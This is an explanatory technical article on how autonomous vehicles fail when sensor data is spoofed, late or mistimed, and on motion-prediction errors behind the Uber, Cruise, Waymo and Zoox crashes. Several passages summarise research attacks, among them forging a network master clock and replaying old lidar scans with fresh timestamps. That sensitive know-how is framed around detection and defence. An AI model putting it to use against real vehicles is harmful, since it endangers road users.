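*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a prototype chip that marks pulses by both strength and timing. The chip protected 73 percent of the point cloud under attack and measured distances up to 120 m. The other 27 percent could still matter if it included the points on a pedestrian. According to the paper, FMCW lidar has some natural resistance to spoofing but is too expensive for most cars.

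In *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Liu and colleagues propose using the Doppler shift of the laser light to check whether a signal came from the lidar itself. An echo travels out and back while a foreign signal makes a single trip, so motion shifts their frequencies by different amounts. Ordinary pulsed lidars do not measure this shift and would need new hardware.

Radars can also randomise their timing. An error of 20 nanoseconds in an attacker's timing moves a false object by 3 m, and one of a microsecond moves it by 150 m. When Hunt and colleagues varied the start of each radar frame by up to about 3 microseconds, their false objects no longer appeared where intended. But the attacking system detected the randomisation and switched to interference covering a wide range of distances and speeds, and the radar still lost the real car. Hunt and colleagues knew of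 no car radar on sale in 2023 that could randomise its timing like this.

Both kinds of sensor therefore have a better defence against false objects than against hidden ones. Sato and colleagues note that their hiding attack scatters points in a distinctive random pattern that software should be able to detect, and recommend that the vehicle slow down when it does. Recovering the hidden scene is harder, since jamming can leave almost pure noise in the point cloud. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attempt to do this from the full returning signal, before the lidar reduces it to points.

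*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic signals instead of light to add or remove lidar points and to switch the unit off. Authenticating laser pulses might not stop these attacks, because the interference acts on the lidar's circuits.

### Spoofing on public roads

Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a road crash to spoofing. The closest claim is in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (2026), by Zhong, Fang and colleagues at the carmaker BYD. They write that malicious interference with lidar data once caused a driving system to plan a wrong path, but they give no date, place or source and do not mention a crash.

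The lack of cases is consistent with how difficult the attacks are, since they require skill and costly equipment and the target keeps moving. But an investigator could easily miss an attack, so the lack of cases is limited evidence that none have happened. A log like the one from the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, which covered only the lead vehicle, would show a spoofed car as an ordinary lead vehicle and a car hidden by an attack as an empty lane. To tell an attack from a fault, investigators would need the raw sensor signals from before the crash, which cars seldom keep.

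## Late and misaligned sensor data

A spoofed reading is false, but an accurate reading can also mislead the planner if it is old or carries the wrong time.

### Old data

The error in distance equals the closing speed multiplied by the age of the data. At 30 m/s, data that is 0.1 s old places a stopped car 3 m too far away. This hardly matters at 120 m, where the deceleration needed to stop in time rises only from 3.75 to 3.85 m/s².

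Old data does more harm when the other vehicle changes speed. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the front one brakes at 8 m/s². If the data is 0.3 s old, the planner in the rear car overestimates the front car's speed by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 m/s. One second into the braking, the true closing speed is 8 m/s, but the planner uses 5.6 m/s. If the front car then held its speed, the rear car would need to brake at 1.2 m/s² to avoid hitting it, but the planner calculates 0.6 m/s². Radar has the same problem, since its Doppler reading gives the speed at the time of measurement. Smoothing in the tracker can add to the delay.

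The time a neural network takes to run is only part of the delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of a driving network, DriveVA, on a real vehicle. The network's computing time alone met a 1.2 s deadline, but the median delay from sensor input to published plan was 1.50 s, and every plan was late. A vehicle at 10 m/s travels 15 m in 1.5 s. In *DrivingBench* (2026), language models drove a Toyota Corolla. With the fastest model, the car typically moved about 4 m between the capture of a camera image and the command that followed it.

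### Wrong time stamps

When software works out speed from two positions, an error in the time between them becomes an error in speed:

computed speed = true speed × true interval / stamped interval

The table shows a car 100 m away with a true closing speed of 30 m/s.

| | Correct stamps | Stamps too close together | Stamps too far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between measurements | 0.10 s | 0.15 s | 0.10 s |
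| Time between stamps | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.15 s |
| Change in distance | 3.0 m | 4.5 m | 3.0 m |
| Computed closing speed | 30 m/s | 45 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Computed necessary deceleration | 4.5 m/s² | 10.1 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

A vehicle can overestimate or underestimate closing speed if its computer timestamps sensor readings when they arrive instead of when they were taken. If the first of two readings is delayed 50 ms more than the second, the timestamps are too close together, so the calculated closing speed is too high and the vehicle may brake unnecessarily. If the second is delayed more, the calculated speed is too low and the planner underestimates the danger. This second error recurs when the computer slows down as traffic gets denser, because each reading is delayed more than the last.

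A constant delay cancels out when software calculates speed from one sensor, but it causes errors when software combines sensors. If a lidar's clock is 50 ms behind a camera's, their position estimates for the same car differ by 1.5 m at a closing speed of 30 m/s, and the tracked position jumps whenever the software switches between them.

Clocks can also drift together. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) simulated small random timing errors over an 8.5-minute drive, then added a shared drift of 10 ms every 30 s. The average position error rose from 0.12 to 0.67 m when measured against the intended moments, but stayed at 0.41 m when only the spacing between readings counted. Shared drift leaves the sensors consistent with each other but out of step with any computer that keeps the right time. After 8.5 minutes the shift is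 about 0.17 s, in which a car at 30 m/s travels about 5 m.

### Sensors that measure at different moments

Sensors can capture the same scene at different times even when all their clocks are correct. A rotating lidar sweeps past each camera's view at a different time, and it also smears moving objects within a scan. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) found that lidar and images matched best when three cameras were delayed by 30, 50 and 65 ms.

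According to *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the robotaxi company Zoox triggers each camera as the lidar beam reaches the end of that camera's view. Its radars run on their own timing to avoid interference and resolve wrapped speeds. In a 30-minute log from a busy area, some lidar or camera data still arrived one frame (0.1 s) late.

Kuhse and colleagues measured how far timing offsets between sensor readings shift a detected object's position. When each reading was within 100 ms of a common moment, the average position error was 0.27 m and the largest was 3.5 m. If an error of 0.27 m appeared in one scan and was gone in the next, 0.1 s later, it would produce a false speed of 2.7 m/s, as would a jump of the same size in the object's apparent centre.

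### Dropped and repeated frames

When a frame is dropped, the tracker can fill the gap for a while by prediction. In a test of driving software described in *ADPerf* (2025), the tracker declared an obstacle gone after missing it for more than a second. When the obstacle reappeared, its track had no history, so the software predicted its path badly. The software then replanned so often that the car froze.

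A repeated frame is worse than a missing one because its data looks fresh. Suppose a vehicle is closing at 30 m/s on a stopped car 100 m ahead, and its lidar repeats the same scan for the next 0.3 s with new time stamps. The measured distance stays at 100 m, so the closing speed appears to be zero and the stopped car appears to be moving ahead at 30 m/s, the vehicle's own speed. When the lidar recovers, the distance drops to 88 m in a tenth of a second, which implies a closing speed of 120 m/s. The tracker may reject that reading as impossible. If the lidar had sent nothing, the tracker would have kept the correct closing speed of 30 m/s.

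*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) replaced between 10 and 90 percent of frames with stuck ones, and detection got worse in proportion to the share replaced.

### Tesla's October 2021 recall

A similar timing fault has caused phantom braking in customers' cars. On 23 October 2021 Tesla released a software update to drivers testing Full Self-Driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update could break communication between two chips when a car came out of a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran "less consistently than expected" and could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which set off false collision warnings and emergency braking.

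The report does not explain how irregular running produced negative velocities, but the formula for wrong time stamps suggests one possible cause. Suppose a Tesla at 15 m/s follows a car at 5 m/s, closing at 10 m/s. If images reach the network at twice the assumed interval, it computes a closing speed of 20 m/s. The car ahead then seems to be travelling at 15 − 20 = −5 m/s, as if reversing towards the Tesla.

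Tesla received reports from drivers the next morning. It cancelled the update where it could, switched off the warnings and emergency braking on affected cars or returned them to older software, and began sending out a corrected version on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes. The corrected version restored communication between the chips, but the report mentions no new check that would catch irregular timing from another cause.

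### One late stream, on recorded data

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) deliberately delayed sensor streams without altering their content. The fusion software they studied pairs a camera image with a lidar scan if their time stamps are close enough (within 0.1 s in their set-up), but does not check whether the two show the same moment. An attacker inside the vehicle's network could tamper with the shared clock, forge time stamps on a hijacked sensor controller, or resend old scans with new time stamps.

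The researchers tried the clock attack on a bench network of small computers. One computer advertised itself as the best clock, and the others adopted its time. The attacking computer then set the time back by 0.2 s every 0.22 s. The fusion computer accepted pairs of sensor readings whose timestamps matched, even though the sensors had captured them too far apart in time.

Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect on detection by delaying the lidar data, the camera data or both by one to five frames in recorded drives. They tested MVXNet on the KITTI recordings and BEVFusion on the nuScenes recordings. Both detectors fuse camera and lidar data. The table gives average precision out of 100.

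| Detector | Object | No delay | Lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion | Motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Late camera data barely affected MVXNet but lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4 percent. When the camera and lidar data were both one frame late, that score fell to 9.6. One frame is 0.1 s in KITTI. In nuScenes it could be 0.05 s, the interval between lidar scans, or 0.5 s, the interval between labelled frames.

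The score requires the predicted box to overlap the true one, and a late scan puts an otherwise good box where the car used to be. These falls therefore do not mean that the software stopped detecting nine cars in ten. The paper's images show boxes shifted towards past positions, along with some missed objects. A constant delay also leaves the measured closing speed of a steadily moving car correct, so the detection scores are a poor guide to errors in closing speed.

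Tracking results on a third model, MMF-JDT, support this. Delaying the camera by three frames cut the tracking score for cars by 73 percent. Delaying both streams by five frames cut it by only 1.4 percent, while random delays of up to five frames cut it by 60.5 percent. Irregular timing therefore harmed tracking far more than a uniform delay. The tracking score is a poor guide to safety, though, because it dropped only 1.4 percent when every position was half a second old, and a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m in that time.

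In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues compared four detectors on four recorded scenes with delays of 0.2 to 1.6 s. The table shows the share of objects found in urban traffic, counting an object as found if the detected box overlapped the true one by more than half.

| Detector | How it fuses | No delay | Camera 0.2 s late | Lidar 0.2 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
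| CLOCs | Combines each sensor's finished detections | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | Searches the lidar data where the camera found an object | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| EPNet | Combines partly processed data | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| VirConv-L | Combines raw data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that fusing raw data is the most robust approach, though they tested only one detector of each type. With the lidar 0.2 s late, VirConv-L still found a surprisingly high 66 percent of objects on the motorway, even though an oncoming car comes about 11 m closer in that time when both cars travel at 100 km/h.

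### Late data in closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions change what happens next, so a perception error can cause a crash. Shahriar and colleagues ran the driving software Autoware in a simulated part of Tokyo and impersonated its three lidars, sending an older scan with a new time stamp just before each genuine one was due. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another, it made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already passed.

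The two runs show that replayed data can affect braking, but they do not provide a crash rate. The simulated vehicle also detected obstacles mainly with lidar, so its crash does not test the fusion models above. The runs used no physical vehicle, and the attacker needed access to the network and detailed knowledge of it.

An attacker can also delay data by giving the perception software more to process. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists the SlowTrack attack, which made a camera pipeline take 28.4 times as long on average and had a crash rate of about 95 percent. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a sticker that slowed the software led to a collision in all 40 runs of a simulated car-following test.

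Ordinary delay can be just as harmful. In closed-loop tests in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the software completed at least 92 percent of its routes with added delays of up to 100 ms. At 200 ms it completed at most 8 percent and collided on at least 83 percent. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a slower decline in the CARLA simulator, from a driving score of 75.6 at 100 ms to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at one second. The delay a system can tolerate varies. In the SWIFT test the planner also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the scores reflect both older data and less frequent decisions.

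*Beyond Planning* (2026) separates the effect of delay from that of update rate by fixing the delay at 0.1 s and running perception less often. When perception produced five results a second, driving collapsed if the controller held its last command until the next result, but stayed stable if a control step of less than 0.5 ms kept updating the command in between.

### Predicting forward to the present

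If the software knows how old a reading is, it can correct for the age:

present distance = measured distance − closing speed × data age

The correction depends on an accurate closing speed. If the track has a closing speed of 10 m/s instead of the true 30 m/s, two thirds of the error remains. If the timestamp is wrong, the correction also moves the object by the wrong amount.

Correcting for late data, like correcting smeared lidar scans, requires each moving object's own speed. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to estimate the speed at each point on a map of the surroundings, then multiplies that speed by the time offset between two sensors and shifts the older data by the result. With one sensor 0.5 s late, this raised the detection score for moving objects by 16.6 percent on one detector and 11.9 percent on another, compared with correcting only for the vehicle's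 own movement.

Fan and colleagues added some late data to their detector's training set. Their original model found 74.5 percent of cars when the sensors were synchronised but 45.6 percent when the camera was 0.1 s late. For pedestrians, the share fell from 37.6 to 5.7 percent. When they added late data equal to 1.25 percent of the original amount, the model found 73.7 percent of cars and 34.4 percent of pedestrians with the late camera. Both models received each point's time offset as an input, so the improvement came from the training data. Adding around 20 percent late data made the model worse with both synchronised and late sensors.

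Late camera data badly hurt Fan and colleagues' detector but hardly affected MVXNet, probably because their detector works in the camera's view and shifts the other sensors' points to the camera's time.

### Time stamps, age limits and watchdogs

All these corrections need the true capture time. The sensor's own hardware is the best place to record it, at the moment of measurement, because a timestamp added later by software includes any time the reading spent waiting. *Boxi* (2025), which describes a robot's sensor unit, warns that task scheduling on a computer can introduce larger errors than precise positioning allows. The vehicle's network keeps the clocks synchronized, typically to within a microsecond, in which a car at 30 m/s moves 0.03 mm.

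Network clocks usually lack protection against a false master clock, as the bench test showed. Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed time stamps, message counters that only increase, and several independent time sources. They also built a detector that learns how camera and lidar data normally match. On the two datasets, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 against constant delays and 0.92 and 0.88 against random ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The group's later detector, in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, averaged 0.95 when one sensor was late. As with checks for spoofing, real attacks are so rare that most alarms would probably be false.

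An age limit is simpler. The software compares each reading's capture time with the current time and rejects readings that are too old. The table shows which errors forward prediction can and cannot correct. The second column assumes a closing speed of 30 m/s, and the last two columns assume that the car ahead starts braking at 8 m/s² just after the measurement.

| Data age | Distance error, uncorrected | Distance error after prediction | Speed error after prediction |
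|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.04 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 9 m | 0.4 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m/s |

Prediction removes most of the distance error for half a second, but it cannot detect that the other driver has braked. Fan and colleagues suggest using a late sensor's data until it is about 0.15 s old, then dropping that sensor. Without the camera, their model still detected 69.6 percent of cars.

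A watchdog detects when data stops arriving. It is an independent timer that resets with each new reading and triggers a fallback if it runs out. A frozen sensor can defeat a simple watchdog because messages keep coming, so the timer should reset only if the capture time has advanced and the content has changed. Real sensors are noisy, so two raw images that match in every pixel are almost certainly the same image.

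### When the data expires

When a car's data has expired, a planner should, to be safe, allow for the worst the car could have done since the last reading, rather than delete the car or keep assuming that it holds its last speed.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 45 m apart, when the rear car's data stops. In the worst case, the front car has just begun to brake at 8 m/s² and will stop in 56 m, so the rear car has 45 + 56 = 101 m in which to stop. It needs 64 m to stop at 7 m/s² and covers 30 m every second before it brakes, so it must start braking within about 1.2 s. With a 30 m gap it has 0.7 s, which includes the time the brakes take to build up. With the 45 m gap, if the rear car brakes gently at 2 m/s² as soon as the data stops, it can wait about 1.8 s before braking hard.

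The vehicle's response can therefore get stronger as the data gets older. The planner can rely on prediction for the first one or two missed frames. If the data is still missing after that, it should ease off to widen the gap, and brake firmly only when the deadline arrives. This avoids an emergency stop for every dropped frame. If other sensors still detect the car ahead, the vehicle can keep driving with those at a lower speed. In a Level 2 car the driver also needs an alert, but a driver who takes 2 s to respond would miss both deadlines in this example.

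The computer should also discard any plan that arrives after its deadline and keep following the last one that came on time, correcting for the vehicle's current position. Each plan should end in a safe stop, so that the vehicle stops by itself if no new plan arrives.

When the data returns, the tracker should search everywhere the car could have gone in the meantime. If it searches only where the car would be at a steady speed, it may treat a car that braked as a new object and estimate its speed from scratch.

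## Uber, Cruise and Waymo: objects seen but their motion misjudged

Even with accurate, timely data, the planner goes wrong if the software mispredicts how a detected object will move. Vehicles from Uber, Cruise and Waymo crashed for this reason between 2018 and 2023, and one from Zoox did so in 2025. The NTSB published an investigation of only the Uber crash. The technical accounts of the others come from the companies, mainly in recall reports filed with NHTSA.

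### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90 SUV, was heading north in the right lane of Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 s and 3.9 s, and the others are calculated from the SUV's logged speed. The last column shows the steady braking needed to stop the SUV in the remaining distance.

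| Time before impact | Software's label | Predicted movement | Distance | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) | Stationary | 99 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, by turns | Stationary and along the left lane, by turns | 72 to 51 m | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
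| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | 49 m | 4.1 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 47 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |

For the first 4.1 s, the Uber SUV's software tracked the pedestrian as an object outside the SUV's path. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the SUV needed about 42 m to stop. It could have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted her path about 2.2 s or more before impact.

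The system logged no sensor or system failure on the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. Distance was not the problem, and closing speed probably wasn't either, because the gap to someone walking straight across a road shrinks at about the vehicle's own speed, which was 20 m/s here.

The software misjudged her crossing velocity by predicting that she would stand still. If she was walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s, the error was only 1.4 m/s, but in 2.5 s she would have covered 3.5 m. That is about the width of a lane, and it was enough to take her from the left lane into the SUV's path.

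### Why the software missed her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. When the label changed, the software stopped using the past positions. An object newly labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay still. The software counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the SUV's path.

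At ten scans a second, the pedestrian would have moved only 0.14 m between scans, so the software needed about half a second of positions to distinguish her movement from measurement error. But between 3.8 and 2.7 s before impact, the software reclassified her several times, and each change left it with a single position and no estimate of her speed. It had also dropped the radar's speed estimate when the lidar first detected her, though that might not have helped much, because Doppler radar does not measure speed across its line of sight.

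The lost tracking history only partly explains the wrong prediction. The table lists every change of label or predicted path and shows none between 2.6 and 1.5 s before impact, so the label stayed "bicycle" for those 1.1 s. In that time she would have walked about 1.5 m sideways. The software had her positions throughout and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it gave to a bicycle in a traffic lane. A longer track would have helped only if the software had given the observed movement more weight than the goal.

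The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. If it had done so continuously, it could have predicted her path from her observed speed, but it still would not have assigned her a goal, because it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, yet its software assigned them no goal. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them to handle these encounters. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

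### The last 1.5 seconds

At 1.5 s before impact, the software labelled the pedestrian "other" again and predicted that she would stay where she was, partly in the SUV's lane. The planner then chose a path around her to the right, which was safe only if she stood still, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 s, the software placed her fully in the SUV's path, and the swerve was no longer possible.

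The software now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking beyond the system's limits. Uber had programmed a response called action suppression, in which the system held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

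During that second the SUV covered about 19 of the remaining 22 m. The system then checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Braking could not, and in that case the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, without full braking to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 s before impact. The SUV had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only for a planned right turn at the next junction.

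Removing the one-second pause would have made little difference by itself. If the system had started braking 1.2 s before impact under the same limits, the braking would still have been building up when the SUV reached the pedestrian, and the SUV would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Police calculated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. If it had braked that hard from 1.2 s before impact, it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at a very low speed.

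An earlier prediction would have helped far more than any of these changes. At 3.9 s, braking at 2.7 m/s² would have been enough, with little discomfort for passengers.

### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The operator looked towards the bottom of the centre console from about 6 s until 1 s before impact, and began steering 0.02 s before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by a personal cell phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one.

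The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between competing braking commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The warning came 2.5 s before impact and the braking 1.4 s before. The SUV missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, the SUV did not have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a physical test gave similar results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle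 safety organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle under similar conditions, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

Volvo's simpler system probably had a better chance of preventing this crash than the experimental one that replaced it. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its abilities removed a layer of protection.

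### Uber's changes and its own simulation

Before Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it changed how the software predicts movement. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian intends to cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's warning and braking could stay on.

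Uber told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. That is weak evidence for the conditions in Tempe, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in 9 m from 25 mph and in 29 m from 45 mph, so at the higher speed the software has to decide to brake for objects much farther away, where mistakes are more likely.

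The NTSB asked Uber to estimate the effect of the changes, so Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version detected and correctly classified the woman about 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross the SUV's path and began controlled braking more than 4 s before impact. Stopping from there would have required a deceleration of about 2.6 m/s².

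The company ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail. The new software also included unrelated changes, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed. Running both versions on many other recorded crossings would have been a better test. The result does support the conclusion that the sensors had collected enough data to avoid the crash.

### San Francisco, 23 March 2023

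In San Francisco, the software in a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, relied on out-of-date history about an object. Uber's software had made nearly the opposite mistake by discarding an object's history too readily.

A city bus pulled out from a stop in front of the Cruise car, which was driving without a human operator. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car first detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late and ran into the back of it at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The crash damaged the car's front fender and injured no one.

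The software modeled the bus as able to bend, with the rear section following the front. It therefore predicted the path of the front section, which it could no longer detect, and used that path to predict the rear's motion. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* to NHTSA (2023) gives three conditions for the error. The car must first detect both sections, the rear must then hide the front completely, and the bus must slow down close to the car within a few seconds.

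The software wrongly treated the bus as still moving forward with traffic, even though data from the bus's rear section, directly ahead and in full view, contradicted this. If the car were following 10 m behind the bus, both at 8 m/s (18 mph), when the bus began to brake at 2 m/s², the software would treat the closing speed as zero throughout.

| Time after the bus starts braking | True gap | True closing speed | Braking needed to stop behind the bus |
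|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 9.0 m | 2 m/s | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 6.0 m | 4 m/s | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 3.8 m | 5 m/s | 5.3 m/s² |
| 3.0 s | 1.0 m | 6 m/s | 16 m/s² |

In this example the car can still stop comfortably after two seconds, but after three it cannot stop in time. The rear section's positions would have revealed the error well before then, because after one second the bus would be a metre closer than the software had predicted, which is too much to dismiss as measurement noise.

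The mistake was to let the prediction for the hidden section of the bus override the measured speed of the visible one. Linking the two sections is reasonable, because the front of a bus shows where the rear will go in a turn, and treating them as separate vehicles would produce some odd predictions. It is also reasonable to keep predicting an object's movement for a moment after it disappears, as trackers do when they miss a frame.

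Cruise traced the error to a software release of 12 January 2023, so its cars had driven with it for ten weeks. It updated all its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and then filed a recall covering 300 units of the driving system. Cruise says its tests showed that the error would not recur, but neither its account nor the recall report describes the software change. At the time, its cars had driven over a million miles without a human operator and had no other collision of this kind. Its simulations also suggested that such a collision was very unlikely even in similar conditions.

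### Phoenix, 11 December 2023

In Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup hung out at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had riders, nobody was hurt, and both collisions were at low relative speed.

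According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted, the error could arise when the rearmost axle of a towed vehicle was steered well to one side. Because the pickup faced backwards, its steerable front wheels would be on that axle. If those wheels are turned, the pickup keeps rolling at an angle to the tow truck. At 20 degrees, the trailing end of a 5.5 m pickup would be about 1.9 m to the side, roughly half a lane.

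Waymo says in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software incorrectly predicted the pickup's future motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo does not say what the software predicted. The software may have assumed that a vehicle moves in the direction it points, or that a towed vehicle swings into line behind the one pulling it. Both assumptions are common, and either would have led it to predict that the pickup would move left, out of the Waymo car's lane.

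Suppose the trucks were travelling at 10 m/s and the software assumed that the pickup was moving along its own length, 20 degrees to the left. It would give the pickup a sideways speed of

10 × sin 20° = 3.4 m/s

and predict that the lane would be clear within a second. The pickup's true sideways speed was about zero. Half a second later it would be 1.7 m from where the software had expected it, an error far too large to miss.

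The Waymo cars probably had several such half-seconds, because they were closing on the pickup slowly. But a system that makes a new prediction from every scan starts each time from the latest measured position, so it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Each time, it locates the pickup correctly but predicts that it is about to move away. To find the error, the software has to store its earlier predictions and compare them with what happened. If it then relies on observed movement whenever an object repeatedly fails to move as predicted, it can cope with a combination of vehicles that it does not recognise.

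The second collision happened because both cars were running the same software. A different human driver arriving minutes later might not have misjudged the pickup, but an identical car in nearly the same position was likely to repeat the mistake. A situation that one car rarely meets can therefore cause several crashes across a fleet before the company intervenes.

Waymo began updating its fleet on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall, filed on 16 February, covered 444 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. As with Cruise, the public documents do not describe the change in detail. Waymo considers such encounters exceptionally rare, which is plausible given the odd configuration. By then, its fleet had driven over 10 million miles without human drivers.

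The recall counts cover all driving systems that ran the affected software, not only those that crashed. Both companies owned all their cars and updated them remotely or in their own depots, so the recalls served mainly as a public record of the fault.

### Las Vegas, 8 April 2025

Zoox's software made a similar error in Las Vegas, where an empty robotaxi hit a passenger car without injuring anyone. The car was creeping out of a driveway at right angles to the robotaxi's lane. The software predicted that the car would drive on, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. But the car stopped to let it pass, and the robotaxi hit it despite braking hard, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025).

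In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the robotaxi's lane. The prediction was understandable while the car was moving, but the car's stop contradicted it.

That data arrived late and was hard to interpret. If a car creeping at 1 m/s brakes to a stop over half a second, it travels 0.25 m instead of the 0.5 m it would have covered at a steady speed. The software has to detect that 0.25 m difference, while a robotaxi travelling at 45 mph covers 10 m in the same half second. Comparing earlier predictions with what happened would have worked well in Phoenix, where the error persisted, but it helps much less when the other driver changes course at the last moment.

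Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the condition occurred only above 40 mph. The recall report does not say why, but the likely reason is stopping distance. Braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs 9 m to stop from 25 mph and 23 m from 40 mph, so at lower speeds the robotaxi would have had room to correct the error.

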